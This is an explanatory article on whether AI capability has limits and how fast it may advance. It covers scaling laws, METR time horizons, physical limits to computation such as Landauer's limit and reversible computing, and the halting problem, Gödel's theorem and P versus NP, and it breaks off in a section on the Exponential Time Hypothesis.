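# Are there limits to AI capability, and how fast will it advance?

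## What does it mean to say that AI has, or lacks, a limit?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do things people need thought to do, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or finding the fault in a program. A system's capability is the range of tasks it can complete and how reliably it can complete them, whether or not anyone uses it for those tasks. The most capable systems today are large neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that developers tune on huge amounts of data. These networks have improved quickly since about 2012. Researchers disagree about whether they will stop improving and, if so, when and at what level of capability.

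Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two questions: how far AI can go, and how fast it will get there. A person can be fairly sure about one and quite unsure about the other. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence, at least if large collectives of AI systems count. Yet they expect that it will remain difficult to predict when progress will level off, and at what height. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to shape, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found three courses plausible up to 2030: progress could slow or stop, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. Conversely, an engineer may have good grounds for expecting next year's models to follow the recent trend, but no opinion about the best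 machine anyone could ever build.

### Four kinds of limit

Some limits follow from physical law. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. Two chips 300 metres apart in a data centre therefore need at least a millionth of a second to pass a message, whatever anyone invents.

Other limits follow from mathematics. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. The proof holds for computers of any size and speed. A bound that follows from physics or mathematics is a hard limit, and no invention can remove it.

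A particular method can also have its own ceiling. A chess program that tries to follow every line of play to the end fails because there are too many lines for any computer to search. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in this way on almost everything except toy problems, however much computation it gets. Programmers got past this ceiling by switching to methods that use shortcuts, such as estimating how good a position is, to avoid most of the search. Whether today's neural networks have a similar ceiling is an open question. Genewein and colleagues name continual learning (continuing to learn after training has ended), very long inputs and robust planning as clear weaknesses, but nobody has shown that more training of the same kind could not fix them.

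Finally, there are bottlenecks, which are scarce inputs that slow progress until someone supplies more or finds a way to need less. Developers train language models on human-written text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Systems might instead learn from data they generate themselves, in simulations or by acting in the world. But with today's models, training on a model's own output can make the next model worse.

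The common statement that there is "no fundamental physical barrier" to human-level AI is modest. It rules out physical law as an obstacle, but leaves open whether present methods are good enough and whether there will be enough chips, electricity, data and money. It also applies only to the level of ability the speaker has in mind. A machine as able as a person could be physically possible even if one that does a billion billion times as much on the same power supply is not. The known hard limits are difficult to translate into a list of impossible feats. Genewein and colleagues present a table of these limits, but concede that it does not settle whether a superintelligent system could, for instance, cure ageing.

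### AGI, HLMI and superintelligence

"Human level" needs a definition before anyone can predict when AI will reach it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as able as a human across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on which human. Genewein and colleagues compare the system with the median person. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) sets the standard at most of what a skilled human can do, which is considerably higher.

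Surveys of AI researchers often include questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than AGI because machines would not meet it if people were still better or cheaper at even one task.

Superintelligence is a further level of capability, at which an AI system is far more able than humans, or large groups of human experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this level by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than this group in a tenth of the time or less.

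Events in the autumn of 2026 show how much the date of AGI can depend on its definition. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that company co-founder Greg Brockman had declared AGI to be here. Two months later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including a successor to GPT-6 Astra, on actual work tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Two people who agree on all the facts about the models can therefore date AGI differently. One who requires broad ability on demanding tests can date it to 2026, while one who requires a competent colleague has to put it in the future, and HLMI is later still.

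### Compute and scaling laws

Developers use computation to train a model, which means tuning its parameters, and to run the finished model to produce answers, which is called inference. Both are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of training text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10²⁶ is two orders of magnitude more than 10²⁴. Extra computation at either stage can raise capability. Bengio and colleagues report large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer, which uses extra computation during inference.

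Raw computation understates developers' gains because they have also learned to get more from each FLOP. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the amount of computation by the gain from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends of the past decade. Each year, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computation as the year before, spending on hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. Ten more years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion, but this total depends heavily on the estimates behind it. They also cite an estimate of 6 instead of 3 for the algorithmic factor, which would make the ten-year total about a thousand times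 larger.

What does all this computation buy? Researchers describe the return with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to the errors of models of different sizes. A typical one has the form of a power law:

E = E₀ + A × C^(−a)

Here E is the model's error, for example in predicting the next word of a text it has not seen, and C is the computation spent on training. E₀ is the error that would remain however large C became, and A and a are fitted constants. If a is 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the removable error, E − E₀, by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase takes ten times as much computation and again removes only 11% of what is left. Halving the removable error takes 2²⁰ times the computation, or about a million times. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that would take about six years.

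This is what people mean by diminishing returns, but error is not the same as capability. A slightly lower error may come with the ability to finish a long proof, or with no change that a user would notice. Genewein and colleagues do not settle how the two are related. If each new ability requires a constant multiple of the computation that the last one required, exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear progress, but if abilities grow in proportion to effective compute, they grow exponentially too. Scaling laws have predicted results well over limited ranges, but the simple ones have sometimes failed, so they are regularities in data rather than hard limits.

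### METR's time horizon

Because error is hard to interpret, many discussions of AI's pace rely on a more concrete measure, the time horizon. It comes from METR, a research nonprofit, and measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled human needs to complete it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks are self-contained, can be scored by a program, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which reduces the effect of a single very slow attempt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each. For the 29% of tasks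 without a valid measurement, an expert's estimate is used instead.

An AI agent, which is a model equipped with tools so that it can act over many steps, then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

In this formula, p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and α and β are constants fitted for that agent. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter because the agent has to be more reliable. If β is 0.7, for example, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of roughly one hour.

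These figures measure how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works on them. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, so an AI may reliably solve some and always fail others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that, of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who already knows the code may be much faster. METR (2026) adds that some work is worth giving to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

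The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, the same proportional increase in the horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

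Performance on long tasks is also hard to measure. After METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, the collection still had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November 2026, METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Most of the human completion times in the new collection are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

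### What AI can do in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the best models can complete checkable tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person about a working week. Faisal reports that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. AI has also solved several famous open problems. The same model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

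Results are weaker on work that no program can grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% on some of Epoch's regular jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models had still improved in a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for the newest.

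The gap looks widest in the companies' own data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares models' horizons on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. According to Faisal's account of the same analysis, the real-work horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because the benchmark-based estimates are extrapolations onto METR's scale, not METR's own measurements.

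## What do the laws of physics forbid a computer to do?

A computer stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, in the state of some piece of matter, and it computes by changing those states. The laws of physics therefore set a minimum on how much energy it must turn into heat, and maximums on how many operations it can perform in a second, how much information it can hold and how quickly its parts can exchange signals. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated these limits from a few constants of nature, such as the speed of light.

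### Landauer's limit

In 1949 John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must release some minimum of heat. Rolf Landauer corrected him in 1961. The minimum applies only to operations that destroy information, and for each erased bit it is

E ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature (300 kelvin), Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A joule is the energy a one-watt lamp uses in a second.

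Erasing a bit produces heat because the laws that govern atoms and molecules never take two different states to the same later state. Anyone who knew the exact state of an isolated system could in principle work backwards to its earlier states. An erased memory cell ends up at 0 whether it started at 0 or at 1, so the information about its earlier value has to go somewhere else. Lloyd explains that it goes into the microscopic motion of molecules in the surroundings, which nobody can track. Physicists measure this hidden disorder as entropy. Losing one bit raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat.

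Ordinary computer logic constantly loses information. An AND gate takes in two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, and the gate keeps no record of which one did. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that experimenters confirmed Landauer's limit in 2012.

Cooling the chip does not avoid the limit. Erasing a bit at 4 kelvin releases 75 times less heat than at 300 kelvin, but a refrigerator then has to do work to move that heat into a warm room. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the total would be the same as at room temperature.

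### How far a current chip is from the limit

To compare Landauer's limit with an AI chip, one has to estimate how many bits a FLOP erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, puts it at about ten for 8-bit numbers. Two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, so eight bits disappear, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. The conversion is then short:

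1 joule ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁰ erased bits

3.5 × 10²⁰ bits ÷ 10 bits per FLOP ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

Forethought rounds this down to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule and compares it with about 10¹³ for chips at the time. The specifications of a newer chip are consistent with the second figure. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet lists the Rubin GPU at 17.5 petaFLOPS (1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second) for 8-bit training, and its performance comparisons assume 1,800 watts per GPU, which gives 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. For a complete 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of these GPUs, NVIDIA gives 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or 7 × 10¹² per joule. These are peak rates, and real programs usually get less.

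The Rubin GPU therefore uses about 3.6 million times as much energy per FLOP as the limit requires. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists its predecessor, the B200, at 4.5 petaFLOPS and 1,200 watts, or about 3.8 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, so Rubin is about 2.6 times as efficient at this precision.

Most of the gap comes from the energy each transistor dissipates. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) estimate that a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation dissipates about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, about 35,000 times Landauer's limit. Most of the rest comes from the number of operations per FLOP. A Rubin GPU uses about 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP, enough for a thousand such transistor operations, while the ideal machine erases ten bits, which is a factor of 100. Together, the two factors give 3.5 million, nearly the whole gap.

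Much of that work is moving data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists an energy use of about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules) for a 16-bit FLOP and 600 for sending one bit across a chip. Fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5,000.

The result depends most on the assumption that a FLOP requires ten erasures and that each uses only the minimum energy. The choice of temperature hardly matters, since that minimum is only a quarter higher at 100°C than at 27°C. But an energy barrier as low as Landauer's limit would not reliably protect a bit from random thermal motion, and Ho and colleagues think that reliability requires 10 to 100 times as much energy. They also estimate that even a highly optimised chip must switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit FLOP. With these ranges, switching alone would cap efficiency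 between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule.

Once they include wires and leaking current, their central estimate of the limit for CMOS, the technology of nearly all present chips, is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. This is almost four orders of magnitude below the figure from Landauer's limit, even though it is for 4-bit arithmetic, which is easier. A different kind of switch could exceed the CMOS limit, but the Landauer figure applies to every machine that erases ten bits per FLOP.

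### Energy and speed

Landauer's limit concerns the energy that a computer loses. A separate bound concerns the energy that it contains, and this one limits its speed. For a computer to have done anything, some part of it must have moved into a new state that a measurement could tell from the old one with certainty. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, treat such a change as the elementary step of computation. The Margolus–Levitin theorem gives the shortest time t in which it can happen:

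t ≥ h / 4E

In this formula, h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it could have. In quantum mechanics, a state is a combination of components with definite energies. Each component oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy, and the state changes as the components move out of phase. When E is small, the oscillations are slow on average, so the system takes longer to reach a state distinguishable from its starting one.

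The proof that Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, give needs only a few lines. Let pₙ be the weight of the component with energy Eₙ, and let ħ stand for h/2π. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ pₙ exp(−iEₙt/ħ)

and the two are perfectly distinguishable when S(t) = 0. For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over the components gives

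Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, which is the theorem.

An earlier bound had the same form but used the spread of a system's energy instead of its average. A system with a modest average energy can have an enormous spread, so that bound alone did not rule out very fast computation with little energy. The theorem does. A system that flips back and forth between two states can make at most 4E/h changes a second, and one that runs through a long sequence of different states can make half as many. Adding one joule to a computer can therefore raise its speed by at most about 3 × 10³³ operations per second. Lloyd shows that splitting the energy among many processors does not raise the total, because each one then runs proportionally more slowly.

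Unlike the heat in Landauer's limit, this energy stays in the machine, which can use it again for the next operation.

Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962 by counting all of a computer's mass as energy through E = mc². His limit is mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. Critics objected that he had misread the quantum uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus–Levitin theorem avoids that objection and allows about four times as many operations for the same mass.

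### Memory and distance

Jacob Bekenstein found a bound on the information that any region can contain. A sphere of radius R with total energy E holds at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. To store more, a system needs more distinguishable states, and it can get them only from more room or more energy. Nor can an engineer keep adding energy to the same space, because energy has gravity and enough of it in one place collapses into a black hole.

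A black hole reaches the bound exactly. Lloyd calculates that a kilogram compressed into a black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres and hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 5 petabytes. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data centre has more than twice that in GPU memory alone. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. A kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on every atomic nucleus would hold only about 10²⁵ bits.

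The speed of light also constrains a single machine. NVIDIA's H100, an older AI chip, runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, and Ho and colleagues note that light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle. Parts further apart than this cannot influence each other within a cycle. If the clock ran a thousand times faster, the distance would shrink to a sixth of a millimetre. Engineers can pack the parts closer together, but then they have to remove more heat from a smaller volume.

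The bound applies to steps that have to wait for the results of earlier steps. It does not limit the total number of operations, because distant parts of a computer can work on separate pieces of a problem at the same time. The delays in today's data centres are longer than the speed of light requires, and engineers can shorten them.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd combined these bounds by imagining the most powerful possible computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass served as energy for computing, it would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. He estimated its memory at about 10³¹ bits by calculating the entropy of a litre of pure radiation with that much energy. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times a second, or billions of times in the time a signal took to cross the machine.

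Nobody could build this computer. Its matter would have to turn entirely into energy, producing a plasma at about 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd likens to a thermonuclear explosion. No known material could contain the plasma, and no known technique could control its particles precisely enough to run a program. To correct its errors, the computer would have to radiate the erroneous bits away through its surface. Even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, energy would flow through it at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity would also lower the maximum speed, by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and nine for serial.

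Lloyd also considered a less extreme version made of ordinary matter that would store one bit on each nucleus and use electromagnetic forces to perform logic. He estimated that it could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Even if a FLOP takes a thousand logical operations, that is about twenty orders of magnitude faster than a Rubin GPU.

Heat would stop this machine long before it reached that speed. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, Landauer's limit would require 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts. The whole Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, according to Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, so the one-kilogram machine would need about 170 times as much power. Builders of ever better ordinary computers would reach Landauer's limit before the other three bounds. A computer could go beyond it only by not erasing bits.

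### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit sets no minimum for an operation that keeps all its information, and a computer can work entirely with such operations. One example is the Toffoli gate, which has three input bits and three output bits. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, and running the gate again restores the original values.

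A program built from such gates accumulates intermediate results, and deleting them would release the heat that the gates avoid. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to solve this problem. The computer runs the program, copies the answer onto blank bits and then runs the program in reverse, which returns all the intermediate bits to their starting values so that it can reuse them.

The immediate attraction of reversible gates is that they could recover much of the energy that ordinary gates waste. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing reversible circuits, explains that a circuit can recover the charge it used only if a conducting path leads back out, and that no such path exists until the circuit has undone its computation. An ordinary gate that erases a bit therefore wastes the full energy of switching, which is tens of thousands of times Landauer's limit.

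An ordinary chip changes its voltages abruptly and loses the energy as heat. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers them gradually, so much of the energy returns to the power supply, but the circuit has to run slowly. According to *RENESIS*, the energy used per operation is roughly proportional to speed, so a circuit that runs at half the speed uses about half the energy per operation. If that rule held all the way down to Landauer's limit, bringing a switch there from 35,000 times the limit would make it 35,000 times slower. In practice, slowing down would stop saving energy before that point, because current has more time to leak during a slower operation. A builder can make up for the lost speed by adding circuits, but they raise the cost, as do the extra wiring and the steps that undo each computation.

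Every real device makes errors, and correcting one means removing the random information it introduced, which takes energy by Landauer's limit. Reilly and Lloyd show that with an error rate of ε per step, the entropy to remove is about ε log(1/ε) per step. Even a reversible computer must therefore give off heat in proportion to the number of steps it runs. This heat can still be very small. With one error in ten billion steps, the entropy to remove is about three billionths of a bit per step, some 300 million times less than if the computer erased one bit at every step.

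Working hardware is at an early stage. Superconducting circuits have the lowest losses. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that dissipated 24 kT per junction, about 35 times Landauer's limit at its operating temperature. Markov mentions circuits at 4 kelvin that went below the limit, but says they apparently do not scale to large sizes. He also doubted that conventional chips would gain much from reversible logic, because they lose 30 to 60% of their energy in wires and the repeaters that boost signals along them.

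The most advanced attempt in ordinary silicon comes from Vaire Computing, a company founded in London. Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI*, reported that Vaire first claimed an energy saving of 50% in initial tests. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports a lower saving for the company's test chip, Ice River, which in August 2025 used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, said it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recovers energy. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

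The chip is still very far from an AI processor. Vaire co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*) that the company had put most of its effort into the power supply and kept the logic simple, with adders and shift registers on a 22-nanometre process. A second chip was to focus on logic. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible within 15 years. A 30% energy saving improves efficiency by a factor of about 1.4, whereas a Rubin GPU would have to improve by a factor of 3.6 million to reach Landauer's limit.

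### From operations to abilities

Physics limits computation, but present machines are far below those limits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on the scale of Landauer's as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". Landauer's is the nearest of the four, so none of them will hold back AI developers in the next few years.

It is harder to say what the ceiling means for capability, because these bounds count every operation, useful or not. Lloyd applies the same formulas to a collision between two heavy nuclei in a particle accelerator and finds that it amounts to about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits, though he notes that nobody could use it for a task such as word processing. A better algorithm may solve a problem with a millionth of the operations an older one needed, but the physical bounds are the same for both.

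More computation also brings diminishing returns. If engineers closed the whole gap between a Rubin GPU and Landauer's limit, a developer could use the same electricity to train a model with 3.6 million times as much computation. Without better algorithms, and under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, that would cut the model's removable error by about 53%. None of the four bounds determines what such a model could do.

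## What can no machine compute or predict, however powerful?

Even a computer running at the highest speed physics allows would fail at some tasks. For certain problems, no correct program can exist. For many others, every known correct program takes impossibly long on large cases. Forecasting is also limited because, in some physical systems, tiny measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless.

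### The halting problem

Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another will stop, a task known as the halting problem, takes only a few lines. Suppose someone has written a program H that always gives the right answer. It is then easy to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and does two things:

1. D uses H to find out whether P stops when it runs on its own text.
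2. If the answer is yes, D loops for ever. If the answer is no, D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it either stops or loops forever. If it stops, H must have answered that it would not. If it loops forever, H must have answered that it would stop. H is wrong either way, so no program can do what H was supposed to do.

Many other questions about programs can't be answered in general for the same reason. For example, if we add a command that deletes a file to the end of a program that otherwise deletes none, the new program deletes a file exactly when the original would stop. So no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file.

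The theorem allows a checker that is right about most programs and answers "don't know" for the rest. It also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with N bits of memory has only 2^N possible states, and if it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will repeat itself forever. In principle, an observer could therefore find out whether a program halts by running it for 2^N steps. But this is impractical even for 300 bits, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

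### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a program to check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic can prove every true statement of arithmetic.

Gödel gave each statement and proof a number, so that statements about numbers could also be statements about proofs. He then constructed a sentence, G, which means "this system contains no proof of G". If the system contained a proof of G, it could check that proof and thereby prove the opposite of G, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, so G is true. Gödel also showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

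The halting problem leads to a similar result. Suppose a system proved only truths and could settle every statement of the form "program P stops on input x". A computer could then go through all possible proofs in turn until it found one that settled a given case. That would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows human minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books of 1989 and 1994. It runs as follows:

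1. If a mind is a machine, some formal system F proves exactly the arithmetical statements that the mind can establish.
2. The mind is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its own sentence G.
4. The mind can see that G is true.
5. The mind can therefore establish something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the first step, so the mind is not a machine.

Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. Genewein and colleagues mention his suggestion that this process may involve the collapse of the quantum wave function. They treat his view as a dissent from the widely accepted conjecture that a computer can simulate every finite physical process.

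Most critics attack the fourth step. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that a person can see only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the person would have to know that F is consistent. Nobody knows that human reasoning is consistent, and there are reasons to doubt it. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system for arithmetic on axioms that seemed obvious to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

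Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a mind could be a machine without being able to find out which one. A person who does not know F cannot write down its sentence G, let alone see that it is true. C. H. Whiteley had already offered a human counterpart to G: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can assert it consistently, but this does not show that they can reason in a way Lucas cannot.

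Lucas replied that an inconsistent formal system can prove anything, whereas a person who notices a contradiction in their beliefs gives one up. But a computer can also revise its conclusions. Turing had remarked in 1947 that the theorems restrict only machines that never make mistakes, and current AI systems make many. Gödel was more cautious than Lucas and concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve.

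### Too many routes

Some problems are solvable in principle but take too long. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through n cities. From home he has n − 1 choices for the first stop, n − 2 for the second, and so on, which gives (n − 1)! orders. Each trip is the same length in both directions, so there are (n − 1)!/2 routes. The table shows how long NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data centre, at 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second, would need to find the shortest one, assuming one operation per step and unlimited memory.

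| Cities | Possible routes | Trying every route | Held–Karp method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 0.09 milliseconds | under a trillionth of a second |
| 30 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 200 years | about a billionth of a second |
| 60 | 7 × 10⁷⁹ | 3 × 10⁵¹ years | 6 seconds |
| 100 | 5 × 10¹⁵⁵ | 2 × 10¹²⁷ years | 570,000 years |

Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would still need 4 × 10²¹ years to try every route through 60 cities. The Held–Karp method, published in 1962, is much faster because it reuses work. It stores only the shortest path for each set of cities and each possible last stop, so it needs about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities. But each extra city roughly doubles the work. If engineers closed the 3.6-million-fold gap in energy efficiency between a Rubin GPU and Landauer's limit, the same electricity would be enough for only about 21 more cities.

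Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have efficient algorithms, and NP is the class of those whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Deciding whether a route shorter than 1,000 kilometres exists is in NP, because anyone can add up the distances along a proposed route. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that either this problem and tens of thousands of others all have efficient algorithms or none of them does. A problem at least as hard as these is called NP-hard.

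Nobody has proved P ≠ NP, the conjecture that these problems have no efficient algorithms. So the salesman's problem, unlike the halting problem, is not yet a proven limit. Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026 that he believes the conjecture but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a human or a machine.

Ten days earlier, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture concerns formulas built from additions and multiplications. The proofs show that computing the permanent, a quantity defined for any n × n table of numbers, takes more steps than any fixed power of n. Aaronson notes that researchers have regarded this conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

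### Good answers to hard problems

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would apply only to algorithms that find the exact answer in every case. A delivery company just needs a good route through the actual towns on its list, which is much easier to find than the shortest one.

If going directly from one city to another is never longer than making a detour, a computer can quickly find a round trip at most twice as long as the best one, however many cities there are. It first finds the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities. This network is no longer than the best round trip, because removing one leg from that trip leaves a network that still connects every city. Travelling all the way round the shortest network uses each road twice, so the journey is at most twice as long as the best round trip. Skipping cities already visited can only shorten it.

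In 1976 Nicos Christofides lowered this guarantee from 2 to 1.5 times the best length, and in practice good methods usually come within a few per cent of the best. Researchers have also solved some large cases exactly. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points from a chip design and proved that no other was shorter.

Even good approximations can be hard to compute. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known algorithm always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI has proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that beating the standard method even slightly is NP-hard for many such problems. This result also concerns the worst case. Fortnow writes that even if P ≠ NP, programs, including neural networks, could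 work well on the problems people care about.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

For 27 years many researchers relied on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which has n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives positions for up to three switches, for example 4 off, 7 on and 9 on, and at least one of those switches must be in the position given. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. ETH states that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

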